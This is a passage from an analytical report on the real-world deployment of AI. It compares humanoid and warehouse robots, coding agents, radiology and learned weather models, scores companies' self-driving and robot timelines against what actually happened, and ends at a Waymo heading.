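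Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms at once, in October 2025. By February 2026 it had stopped using Blue Jay but kept the underlying technology, according to an update to the original announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

Very large models have only just come into use for this kind of work. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reported in December 2026 that a model with 62 billion parameters was running on 500 of Amazon's robots. This deployment is much larger than a pilot with three machines, but it covers less than 0.05 per cent of the company's fleet.

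### Shop robots with distant helpers

Telexistence, a Japanese company whose robots restock drinks in convenience stores, runs vision-language-action models in production. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a trial in which Telexistence compared these models with a newer 14-billion-parameter model that also predicts future video.

The stores also depend on people. Rest of World, a news site, reported in 2025 that workers in Manila each watched about 50 of these robots and took over in roughly 4 per cent of cases, for example when a robot dropped a bottle. They steered the arm through a headset. Waymo's staff give advice to the cars, whereas these workers control the robots directly, but having one worker for 50 robots still saves most of the labour. A robot that needs its own full-time operator saves no labour, though it can save money if the operator earns much less than a local worker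 would.

A model that cut those failures from 4 to 1 per cent would let one person watch 200 robots instead of 50. That would save only another 1.5 per cent of the labour needed with one person per machine. The benefit would be larger if the same robot could also do other jobs in the shop.

### Humanoids shipped and humanoids working

Estimates of the number of humanoid robots differ widely, largely because they count different things.

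| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | Sold in 2025 for industrial and professional service use | About 7,000 |
| Alex Zhou, founder of the robot company LinkerBot | Installed in 2025 | About 20,000 |
| The same | Actually working | Low thousands |
| Counterpoint Research | Shipped from January to September 2026 | Over 38,000 |

The first figure comes from Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). IFR leaves out consumer and military machines and counts a robot as humanoid if it looks roughly human and works on its own in places designed for people, even if it has no legs. Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of the robots sold in 2025 did no productive work, because research institutions or companies collecting training data had bought them. Carmakers, among the keenest early customers, were testing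 single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in each plant.

Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports Zhou's estimates and his view that most of the idle machines were bought for entertainment. An analyst at the bank HSBC sees more industrial demand in China, attributing about half of demand to factories, 30 per cent to government and private programmes and 20 per cent to exhibitions and demonstrations. These accounts can be reconciled, because a factory that buys ten humanoids for a trial counts as industrial demand even if it uses them mainly to collect data.

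Shipments have grown quickly in 2026. According to HumanoidMegaHub, Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, with most of the growth coming from theme parks, shops and public venues. Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026) reported that the Chinese maker AgiBot delivered its 20,000th robot in September to a theme park in Zhuhai, where more than 300 of its machines went into regular service. These robots count as deployed because a customer uses them for its business. But entertaining visitors is much less demanding than factory work, because a stumble or a missed gesture does the park almost no harm.

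Unitree, another Chinese maker, said it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Its robots are popular with universities because their prices start at a fraction of those of industrial humanoids. They are best known for dancing and boxing, which is good evidence of balance and strong motors but doesn't show that a robot can pick up an unfamiliar object.

Bank of America expected 90,000 shipments in 2026. If Counterpoint counts the same kinds of machine, then to reach that total makers would have to ship 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third.

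### Humanoids in warehouses and factories

Digit, made by the American company Agility, is the best-documented humanoid robot in paid work, because Agility went public in November 2026 and had to publish its figures. Digit has birdlike legs and claw-like grippers (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). At a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, it lifts open plastic storage boxes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors.

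Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there since 2024, with about 98 per cent accuracy while working. Agility lists three robots at the site but does not publish how many totes each moves per hour, how often the robots are out of service or how often a person has to help. Agility had announced the same 100,000 figure by November 2025, about 17 months after GXO signed its contract, which works out to roughly 280 totes per working day. A person moving one tote every 20 seconds would move that many in a little over an hour and a half. The robots may have spent much of the day waiting for totes, so this estimate does not show how fast they can work.

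Agility's other customers also have very few Digit robots. Schaeffler, a maker of industrial parts, counts three in its American plants, according to Nexithon Technologies, while Agility lists eight in its slides. Toyota's Canadian factories have contracted for seven. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation across all its programmes, about what 32 full-time employees work in a year.

Revenue is equally small. Agility earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026, none of it from selling robots. In an example for investors, the company assumed that one robot would bring in $500,000 over five years. At that rate, three or four robots would bring in the same revenue over six months. In 2025 it had revenue of $1.8 million and an operating loss of nearly $140 million, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026).

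Agility also announced over $300 million in orders for its next robot, Digit 5. The orders come from a single customer with ties to the company, cover 1,000 robots for three years and depend on Agility meeting technical milestones. Agility had built about ten Digit 5s at the time of the announcement. GXO's decision to bring Digit to two more warehouses from early 2027 is more persuasive, since GXO has seen the robot work for two years. Even so, GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said humanoids had not yet earned the company a return, though he expected one in a couple of years. GXO is also testing robots from two other makers.

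Figure, a Californian company, tried its second humanoid at BMW's plant in South Carolina. It reported in November 2025 that the robot had loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture in about 1,250 hours, helping to build more than 30,000 cars. A full-time employee works that many hours in seven or eight months. Figure aimed for no human interventions during a shift, but the job was narrow, as the robot repeated the same few steps with the same kinds of part and the same fixture.

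Chinese factories have reported some faster results. Nexithon Technologies cites an eight-hour trial in which PIABOT's G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the cycle time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. Sewing robots from Aitu separate pieces of fabric successfully 97 per cent of the time and should pay for themselves in about 18 months. But an executive at UBTech, which makes humanoids for factories, told the Financial Times in early 2026 that the company's latest Walker model was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only at certain jobs such as stacking boxes.

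UBTech has opened a plant in Liuzhou designed to build more than 10,000 robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). Agility's factory in Oregon has a similar design capacity. These figures measure how many robots the factories are designed to build, not how many they have built or how many customers need.

Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, was not yet doing a material amount of work even in the company's own factories, where it was mainly learning. Tesla does not expect to ship it to customers before 2027.

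Robots differ in how much they depend on large models. Agility combines conventional control with learning from demonstrations recorded by remote operation and reinforcement learning in simulation, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Balance and walking need fast, specialised controllers, while moving identical totes between known points requires little general knowledge. The few humanoids now in paid use are therefore weak evidence of what large models can or cannot do in robotics.

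### Robots in the home

1X, a California company, began taking orders for a home humanoid called NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it, a remote operator controlled everything she saw it do. Loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes.

1X openly planned to let owners book a remote operator for chores the robot could not do, and to train its model on the recordings. This would provide varied data from real homes, which the experiments on robot models suggest is the most useful kind, and customers would pay part of the cost. But customers must let a stranger see into their homes, and the company must pay one operator for each robot being controlled remotely. Until the model can do most chores by itself, each new customer adds to the company's labour costs.

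### How to read a demonstration

In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a person's hand at the edge of the picture, moving in step with the robot's, and Musk then explained that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. The video showed that the robot's arms and hands could fold a shirt, but it gave no evidence about the model, because a person was making the decisions.

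A cut in a robot demonstration video can hide a failed attempt, a person resetting the scene or a long pause. Playing the video at three times normal speed can make a robot look about as fast as a person when it is much slower. Rehearsal is harder to spot. If the table, lighting and objects are the same as in training, a robot may succeed by repeating a movement that would fail if a cup were 20 centimetres further away. Demonstrations are most informative when an outsider chooses or moves the objects.

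Long unedited runs are much better evidence than short clips. In June 2025 Figure showed a robot sorting parcels for an hour at about four seconds each, with the barcode facing the right way about 95 per cent of the time. At those rates, it would have handled some 890 parcels and turned about 45 the wrong way. A one-minute clip would have shown about 15 parcels and would have had an almost even chance of showing no mistakes.

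PIABOT completed 2,283 tasks without an error in its trial, so by the same reasoning we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 760 tasks, provided that conditions stay the same. That still allows up to six failures a day on a line that runs for 16 hours. Whether a factory can accept this depends on whether each failure drops a part or stops the line.

### Batteries, hands and repair

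Digit runs for two to three hours of heavy use before it needs recharging, according to Sacra's investor profile *agility robotics*. For Digit 5, Agility is aiming for 90 minutes of work and a nine-minute recharge. That would in theory allow nearly 22 hours of work a day, and the company promises more than 20. If the new battery performs as planned, it will raise output more than most software improvements could.

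Claws are good enough for totes and suction for many parcels, but picking mixed small items or assembling parts needs more complex hands, which have more parts that can break. At BMW, Figure found that the forearm, which packs motors and moving cables into a small space, failed more often than any other part of its robot. A better model can use a simple gripper more effectively, as GEN-1.5 did with its dustpan, and can avoid rough movements that wear out joints, but it can't stop cables from fraying after repeated bending.

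### Safety around people

An industrial arm usually works behind a fence, and if someone opens the gate, the safety system cuts the power and the arm stops. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms, so cutting its power could make it fall and injure a nearby worker.

Agility's robots have worked in protected areas away from staff. The company's Digit 5 is meant to detect people and then avoid them, stop or sit down. A separate safety computer would control these responses without needing an internet connection. In 2025 engineers began drafting an international safety standard for robots that have to balance, because the existing rules for industrial robots assume that a machine can stop safely.

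Better perception would make such robots less likely to hit anyone. But safety certification generally requires evidence that a system fails very rarely and predictably, and a large network whose decisions engineers can't trace is hard to certify, however well it performs on average. Waymo uses a separate system to check its model's plans. Wheels avoid part of the problem, since a robot with a wide, heavy base can stop without falling. Much factory and warehouse work takes place on flat floors, where the benefits of legs don't justify the added risk and cost.

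### Price against wages

Agility's example for investors and its large order both imply a cost of about $100,000 a year per robot. The cost per hour depends on how many hours the robot works, and the cost of a given amount of work also depends on its speed. The table assumes 300 working days a year.

| Hours worked per day | Cost per robot hour | Cost of one hour's human output at half a person's speed |
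|---|---|---|
| 8 | $42 | $83 |
| 16 | $21 | $42 |
| 20 | $17 | $33 |

If an American warehouse worker costs an employer $30 an hour, a robot that works 20 hours a day breaks even at 56 per cent of the worker's speed. On a single eight-hour shift, it would have to be 39 per cent faster than the worker. Time spent on repairs or human help raises these thresholds. UBTech's range of 30 to 50 per cent would be below the break-even point in every row of the table, although its robots and the workers they replace cost different amounts from those assumed here.

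Humanoids also have to compete with cheaper machines. The Robot Report's *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (2026) puts the annual market for industrial robot installations at $16.7 billion. Dividing that by the 542,000 robots installed in 2024 gives about $31,000 each. Sacra gives a price of around $150,000 for a Digit humanoid, including help with setting it up. The comparison understates the full cost of a conventional arm, which may also need a fence, special tools and weeks of programming. Still, if a job stays the same for years, a conveyor or fixed arm will usually be the better purchase. A general-purpose robot is worth its higher price only where the work changes often, and the model controlling it must be able to handle those changes.

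Lack of skill is a bigger obstacle to household robots than price. At $499 a month, a robot that did one hour of useful housework a day would cost about $16 an hour, less than most American cleaners charge. It could work slowly and recharge between chores. But it would have to work without a remote operator in thousands of different kitchens, and be safe around children and pets.

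## Software, radiology and weather forecasting compared

Models for programming, radiology and weather forecasting run on computers that users already own or can rent, so they need no new robot hands, batteries or vehicles. These fields therefore show what besides new hardware determines how soon people regularly use a model that does well in tests.

### Ninety per cent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure.

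Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably assumes he meant Anthropic's own. Seven months after the forecast, it estimated that Claude wrote about 50 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged (accepted into its shared code base), and 90 per cent on a minority of teams. By then Amodei had told an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before conceding that the share varied across teams.

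In June 2026 Anthropic said the share had risen above 80 per cent (Ghosh, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, 2026). The company's stock market prospectus then gave a figure of over 90 per cent for September (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026). On the charitable reading, the forecast came true nine to twelve months after its last date. Amodei later told Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. An error of a year or two is very large for a six-month forecast, though it would be small for a ten-year one.

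If he meant programming in general, the forecast had still not come true in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) put the share of code written by AI at most other businesses at 20 to 40 per cent in January 2026. Google's share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 50 per cent in autumn 2025 and 75 per cent in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes an earlier survey by the software company Sonar and warns against averaging such figures, because they count different things.

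| Source of the figure | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Contributions to its code that Claude wrote | September 2026 | Over 90% |
| Google | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | April 2026 | 75% |
| JetBrains survey | Code that agents wrote entirely, by developers' own estimates | May to July 2026 | 47% on average |
| Sonar survey | Code that AI wrote or significantly helped with, by developers' own estimates | 2025 | 42% on average |

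Developers varied widely around the JetBrains average. About 22 per cent had agents write more than 80 per cent of their code, while 23 per cent still wrote most of theirs by hand.

### What a share of code measures

The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much human work AI has replaced. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and an agent adds 900, the agent's share is 90 per cent, even though the engineer writes as much as before.

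Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people wrote 10 per cent of that code themselves, each engineer would be writing over 4.5 times as much as in 2024. This is hard to believe, so either Claude's share is well above 90 per cent or the company measures that share and engineers' output differently. Either way, nearly all of Claude's code is additional to what engineers wrote in 2024. Some of it is work that nobody would have done otherwise, which made up 27 per cent of Claude-assisted work in an earlier Anthropic staff survey.

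In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents raised the number of lines of code added by 30 per cent, but the number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. The bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks each change before the firm accepts it. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. Employment did not change significantly.

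If writing code is a third of the work of delivering a new feature and agents double the speed of writing, the whole job takes five-sixths as long. Output can then rise by only 20 per cent, and longer reviews use up part of that gain. The data end in March 2026, so they miss the latest agents, but better agents won't help much if people must still read everything they write. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues calculated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their agents' output.

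Amodei's forecast therefore covered the part of programming that models could take over most easily. His remark about what programmers would still have to do has proved more accurate than the dates he gave.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that "it might be ten", according to Data Skeptic. Gans, an economist who attended, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice.

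The prediction was about accuracy, and it was at least partly right. Knowable Magazine concludes that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. The best evidence from practice comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In the MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, software scored each scan for risk, and only the riskiest went to two readers. This approach needed 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers than ordinary screening.

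The advice was bad. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and over 400 by 2025, according to The Decoder. The American College of Radiology expects the number of radiologists in the country to grow by 26 per cent over 30 years, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* in Radiology Business. Radiologists' average salary was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which doesn't suggest weak demand. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had taken the advice, the last trainees would have qualified around 2021. If a career lasts 35 years, the country would have lost about 14 per cent of its radiologists since then.

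Some hospitals adopted the technology. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration listed more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48 per cent said they used AI, up from 20 per cent in 2018. Radiologists with an interest in AI were probably more likely to answer.

### Why good scores did not remove the job

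Most of these products detect one thing, such as a broken wrist or bleeding in the brain, while a radiologist has to notice anything that matters. A hospital can't simply add products until they cover everything, because the false alarms add up and someone has to sort them from the real ones. If each product wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy patients and the hospital runs 20 of them on every scan, 88 per cent of healthy patients will get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9^20), assuming the errors are independent. Even at 1 per cent per product, 18 per cent will.

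Scores can also fall when a product moves to another hospital. Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained to detect pneumonia did worse on X-rays from outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. The networks could identify the hospital from the image alone. Pneumonia was far more common in scans from one hospital than in those from the others, so identifying the hospital helped the networks predict pneumonia in the training data but not elsewhere.

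A good model does not automatically make its user more accurate. In an experiment Agarwal and colleagues published in 2023, radiologists saw predictions from a model that was more accurate than most of them. Their diagnoses did not improve on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. A hospital might get better results by letting the model read some scans alone, but it would then need to settle who is liable for a missed tumour.

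Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's work. Dhanoa and colleagues followed radiologists at three hospitals in Vancouver and found in 2013 that they spent about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. The rest included advising other doctors, carrying out procedures and teaching. If software did all the interpreting and nothing else changed, a hospital could manage with 64 per cent as many radiologists. But faster and cheaper reading makes growth in the number of scans more likely, and if scans and the other work both grew by 56 per cent, the hospital would need as many radiologists as before.

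Hinton went wrong when he inferred deployment from performance. He treated accuracy on images as a radiologist's whole job, and so did many people who later cited the tests in his support.

### Learned weather models

A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, divides the air into boxes, and uses a supercomputer to solve the equations of motion and heat for each box. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then feeds its own prediction back in, and after 40 steps it has a ten-day forecast. Errors can build up over these steps, as they do when a model steers a car, although the forecast does not affect the weather itself.

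GraphCast learned from 39 years of global weather records, made up of about 57,000 snapshots at six-hour intervals, each with more than 200 million numbers. It has only 37 million parameters, so its success comes far more from its data and design than from its size.

In 2021 Schultz and colleagues published "Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?" They thought it might one day, but only after several fundamental breakthroughs. Two years later GraphCast was more accurate than the leading European physics-based model on 90 per cent of the measures tested. Forecasts about AI can also be too cautious, though people remember cautious forecasts less well than Hinton's.

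The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026). Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its current model predicts storms three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead, a gain that would normally take about a decade. In early October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

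One storm is weak evidence, but DeepMind also predicted storms' paths more accurately on average over the season. Up to 6 September, its errors at five days were as much as 30 per cent smaller than those of the center's official forecast, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The two were about equally accurate on storm strength, and an older method that blends several models and corrects their biases was more accurate than either.

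The specialists who write the official forecast can see DeepMind's output but still do worse, partly by choice. A model's predicted path for a storm can shift sharply from one run to the next, and officials can't call an evacuation on and off every six hours, so the specialists adjust their forecast gradually and accept some loss of accuracy. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind had the smallest average error, but its forecasts jumped about erratically. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, judged that the official forecast settled on the right path sooner, which the usual test score, average error, doesn't measure.

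Learned models also predict some things poorly. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storms' paths well, but its predictions of their strength were less accurate than a simple historical average would have been. This is probably because its training data describes the atmosphere on a grid too coarse to capture a hurricane's core. DeepMind had added records of nearly 5,000 past storms to the training data for its own model. The European centre introduced a correction in August, which cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 season.

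Physics-based models remain necessary for now because they helped produce the records the learned models train on. Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations, told AFP that specialists matter more than ever because they also study live aircraft and satellite data. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but specialists do still make the decisions for the moment.

### Five conditions

Five conditions might explain why some applications spread faster than others: the supply of data, how serious an error would be, how easily people can check the output, the need for new hardware, and permission to operate.

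| Application | Data | Cost of an error | Checking the output | New hardware | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Huge amounts on the web | Usually small before release | Automatic tests find many errors at once | None | Rarely needed |
| Weather | Decades of global records | High, but a forecaster decides | The weather gives the answer within days | None | The agency decides for itself |
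| Radiology | Many scans, split among hospitals | High | Takes an expert or months of follow-up | Little | Approval for each product |
| Driving | Needs a fleet to record it | Very high and immediate | Rare failures take millions of miles to measure | Cars and sensors | Permits in some places |
| General-purpose robots | Very little | Small for a dropped tote, high near people | Easy for many tasks | Robots, and often better hands | Mostly safety rules |

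Much of deep learning's success in programming and weather forecasting comes from how easily its results can be checked. A programmer can run a test suite in minutes, and developers can use the same tests to train models by reinforcement learning. Forecasters can train a model on records up to 2017, test it on 2018, and then run it beside the old models for a season without risk. A robotaxi company has no equally easy way to find out how often its cars would kill someone.

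The supply of data explains more than a simple count of examples suggests, because a large dataset can still contain very few of the rare events that matter. Even Waymo's training data probably contain almost no serious crashes, whereas 45 years of hurricanes, which are also rare, gave DeepMind thousands of examples.

The rows of the table also run roughly from the most widely used application to the least. Developers estimate that AI agents write almost half of their code, while general-purpose robots do paid work at a handful of sites. But the first products arrived in quite a different order. American regulators cleared the first deep-learning products for radiology in 2017, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, GitHub's coding assistant went on general sale in 2022, and the robot Digit started paid work in a warehouse in 2024. Weather forecasting came last, despite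 having nearly the best conditions, with the hurricane center adopting AI models in 2025.

The conditions are therefore of little use for predicting when a good enough model will exist, because that depends on research. They are more useful for predicting how fast an application spreads afterwards. Learned weather models went from the first competitive results to official hurricane forecasts in about three years. Radiology products took seven years to reach about half of the Europeans surveyed, and even then were used mostly for narrow tasks.

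Even this test is weak, because with five applications and five conditions, anyone free to decide how much each condition counts can explain many different orders of arrival. The fairest comparison is between two applications where one has conditions at least as good as the other's on every count, because the weights then don't matter. Programming has conditions at least as good as those of every other application, and it arrived first if "arrived" means wide use.

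Driving does not fit. Conditions in radiology are at least as good as in driving on all five counts: more data already exist, an error is no more deadly, an expert can check any scan, hospitals need little new equipment, and regulators have approved hundreds of products. Yet Waymo gives half a million rides a week without a driver, while a radiologist still looks at almost every scan. The few exceptions include ChestLink, which has had European approval since 2022 to report on normal chest X-rays by itself.

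The most likely explanation is that some jobs are easier to divide than others. Waymo can pick an area its cars handle well and do the whole job there, which saves the driver's entire wage, and that prospect attracted billions of dollars from investors. A hospital that buys software to detect fractures still has to pay a radiologist to look for everything else in the same image, so the software saves at most a few minutes of the radiologist's time. Breast screening and normal chest X-rays are the closest equivalents to Waymo's limited areas, because the software can do some of the reading without a person repeating it.

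## Deadlines set in public, checked against events

Companies that build driverless cars and robots have been announcing dates for their products since about 2012, and most of those dates have passed. Very few products arrived on time, and several never arrived. How late the others were depends on exactly what each company promised, so comparing the promises with what happened requires some rules.

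### Scoring a promise

A scorer should first write down the prediction's exact words, the event, the date and the promised stage of deployment, from demonstration to general availability. The scorer should then look up what happened and measure any delay.

It is easy to change the meaning of a promise once you know the outcome, so the meaning should be settled first. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience a self-driving car. In April 2017 Waymo invited people around Phoenix to apply for rides with an employee at the wheel. If those rides count, Brin's prediction came true five months before the five years were up. If he meant a car with no driver, it did not come true until October 2020.

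The record should also include each prediction's qualifiers. A company that orders "up to 20,000" cars and buys 500 has broken no promise. A company that promises a launch "subject to regulatory approval" can excuse any delay, unless the scorer checks whether the system was finished and only waiting for a permit.

In the table, delays run from the end of the promised period to the event, or to December 2026 if it hasn't happened.

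| Promise | Due | Stage promised | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, August 2013: commercially viable self-driving in several models | 2020 | General availability | Driver assistance only | 6 years so far |
| Baidu, December 2015: driverless vehicles in use within three years | 2018 | Limited service | Paid rides with no staff in the car from August 2022 | 3 years 8 months |
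| Ford, August 2016: driverless cars in high volume for a ride service | 2021 | Limited service | Ford gave up in October 2022 | Abandoned |
| Tesla, October 2016: Los Angeles to New York without touching the controls | 2017 | Demonstration | An owner reported a similar coast-to-coast drive around the end of 2025 | 8 years |
| Tesla, May 2017: drivers can sleep at the wheel in about two years | 2019 | General availability | Not available | 7 years so far |
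| General Motors, November 2017: driverless rides in big cities | 2019 | Limited service | Paid rides in San Francisco from June 2022, abandoned in December 2024 | 2 years 6 months |
| Waymo, March 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Limited service | About 71,000 rides a day | 4 years so far |
| Waymo, May 2018: driverless rides for everyone in Phoenix | 2018 | Limited service | Opened in October 2020 | 1 year 9 months |
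| Tesla, April 2019: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | Limited service | Over 1,000 purpose-built cars in Texas | 6 years so far |
| Tesla, July 2024: useful humanoid robots in its own factories | 2025 | Internal use | No material amount of work by January 2026 | 1 year so far |
| Tesla, January 2025: unsupervised paid rides in Austin | June 2025 | Limited service | Opened on time, but with an employee in the front seat until at least the end of the year | Over 6 months |

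Four of the promised services did open with no one in the car to supervise. Measured from the day of the promise, Baidu and General Motors each took about 2.2 times as long as they had allowed, Tesla in Austin at least 2.2 times, and Waymo in Phoenix 3.6 times. Doubling the time each company allowed would still have given dates that were a little early. Even that is too optimistic as a general rule, because these figures exclude the services that never opened.

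### Which promises people remember

The table is a selection, and famous failures are the easiest to find, so a list fixed before the outcomes were known is a fairer test. Brooks (2023) reproduced a chart of industry executives' predictions about driverless cars as they stood in March 2017. By the end of 2025, 18 of the 20 predicted dates had passed. None of those 18 predictions had come true, even late, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

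If the 18 predictions had been independent, that result would be unlikely with a true success rate above about 15 per cent. But the executives read the same news and worried about the same rivals, so the list is closer to one shared mistake than to 18 separate ones. Brooks also chose and judged the predictions himself, and he is strict about what counts as driverless.

Selection can also mislead in the other direction. People who say the sceptics were wrong usually point to Waymo, which survived. Uber sold its driverless-car unit in 2020, and Ford and General Motors closed theirs later. An investor in 2017 could not have known which of these four efforts would last.

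Kept promises also attract less attention. Musk said in June 2025 that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home that month, and one did. He said in January 2026 that production of the Cybercab would start in April, and it did, though very slowly. Both were single events that Tesla could arrange itself, while most of the promises it missed required cars to carry members of the public reliably every day.

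### Tesla

Of 24 predictions with dates that Musk made about self-driving Teslas between September 2013 and July 2023, none came fully true on time. Two came partly true, one when Tesla released its highway assistance in October 2015 and the other when it offered its supervised city-driving software to all North American buyers in November 2022.

The 24 errors are largely one forecast repeated. In December 2015 Musk expected complete autonomy in about two years. In May 2017 he said people would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years, in November 2018 he said "next year", and in 2020, 2021 and 2023 he said it would happen that year. If the forecasts had contained much information, the predicted time remaining should have shrunk steadily. Someone who keeps saying that something is a year or two away will eventually be right once, even if the forecasts contain little information.

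The most famous of these statements dates from April 2019: "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". The number was large because Tesla meant to turn its customers' cars into taxis with a software update. Brooks responded at the time by proposing a count, on 31 December 2020, of the Tesla taxis that had no safety driver, carried paying members of the public to places they chose, and shared ordinary streets with other traffic. He correctly predicted that there would be none.

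Tesla has since narrowed its promise. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, now expects unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. Owners would add their cars to a Tesla-managed fleet, and the cars would drive themselves only where that fleet already operates. In 2016 Tesla was selling cars on the promise that they would take their owners anywhere. If Tesla meets the new date, a scorer should record a limited service in 2027 and count the 2016 promise as still unmet.

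Tesla's hardware promise also failed. The company announced in October 2016 that every new car had the equipment needed for full self-driving. In January 2025, Musk conceded that owners who had paid for the software but had an older computer in their car would need a replacement computer.

On 3 December 2026 Musk told shareholders he was 99 per cent confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). He said he would be "shocked" if it did not (trend.at, 2026, *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können*), but added that regulators would decide when people could use it. This does not contradict Elluswamy's date, because Musk was predicting what the software would be able to do, while Elluswamy was predicting a service. Musk's prediction will be very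 hard to judge, because he did not say how rarely a car must fail for the software to "work", and no one can measure that failure rate in countries where the cars may not drive unsupervised.

A common formula for estimating a success rate from a short record is (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2). With no full successes in 24 attempts, it gives 1/26, or about 4 per cent. That is too low here, because the attempts were not independent and Tesla now carries passengers with nobody supervising in the car, but the record does not support a figure of 99 per cent.

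Several nearer deadlines expire this month. In April 2025, Musk said that millions of Teslas would drive fully autonomously in the second half of 2026. In January 2026, he said that Tesla would have such cars in a quarter to a half of the United States by the end of the year. With less than four weeks left, Tesla operates them in parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida.

*Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) traces the promise that customers would have Cybercabs by the end of 2026 to Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice-president of engineering. Tesla may still meet that deadline, as Musk now says it will sell "a few" in December. Those sales would technically fulfill the promise, but they would not provide much of a product. An owner could not steer the car out of trouble, and *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) notes that the software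 for recovering a stuck car is unfinished.

The dates for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, have slipped in the same way. In 2022 Musk hoped to start production in 2023. In July 2024 he expected useful robots inside Tesla in 2025 and high production for other companies in 2026. He now expects Tesla to make a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, and he expects robots in homes in about a year. He told shareholders that manufacturing is far harder than design because almost every part is new. Tesla is installing a line in Fremont that is meant to eventually make as many as a million robots a year, but Musk did not promise that number for 2027.

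### Waymo

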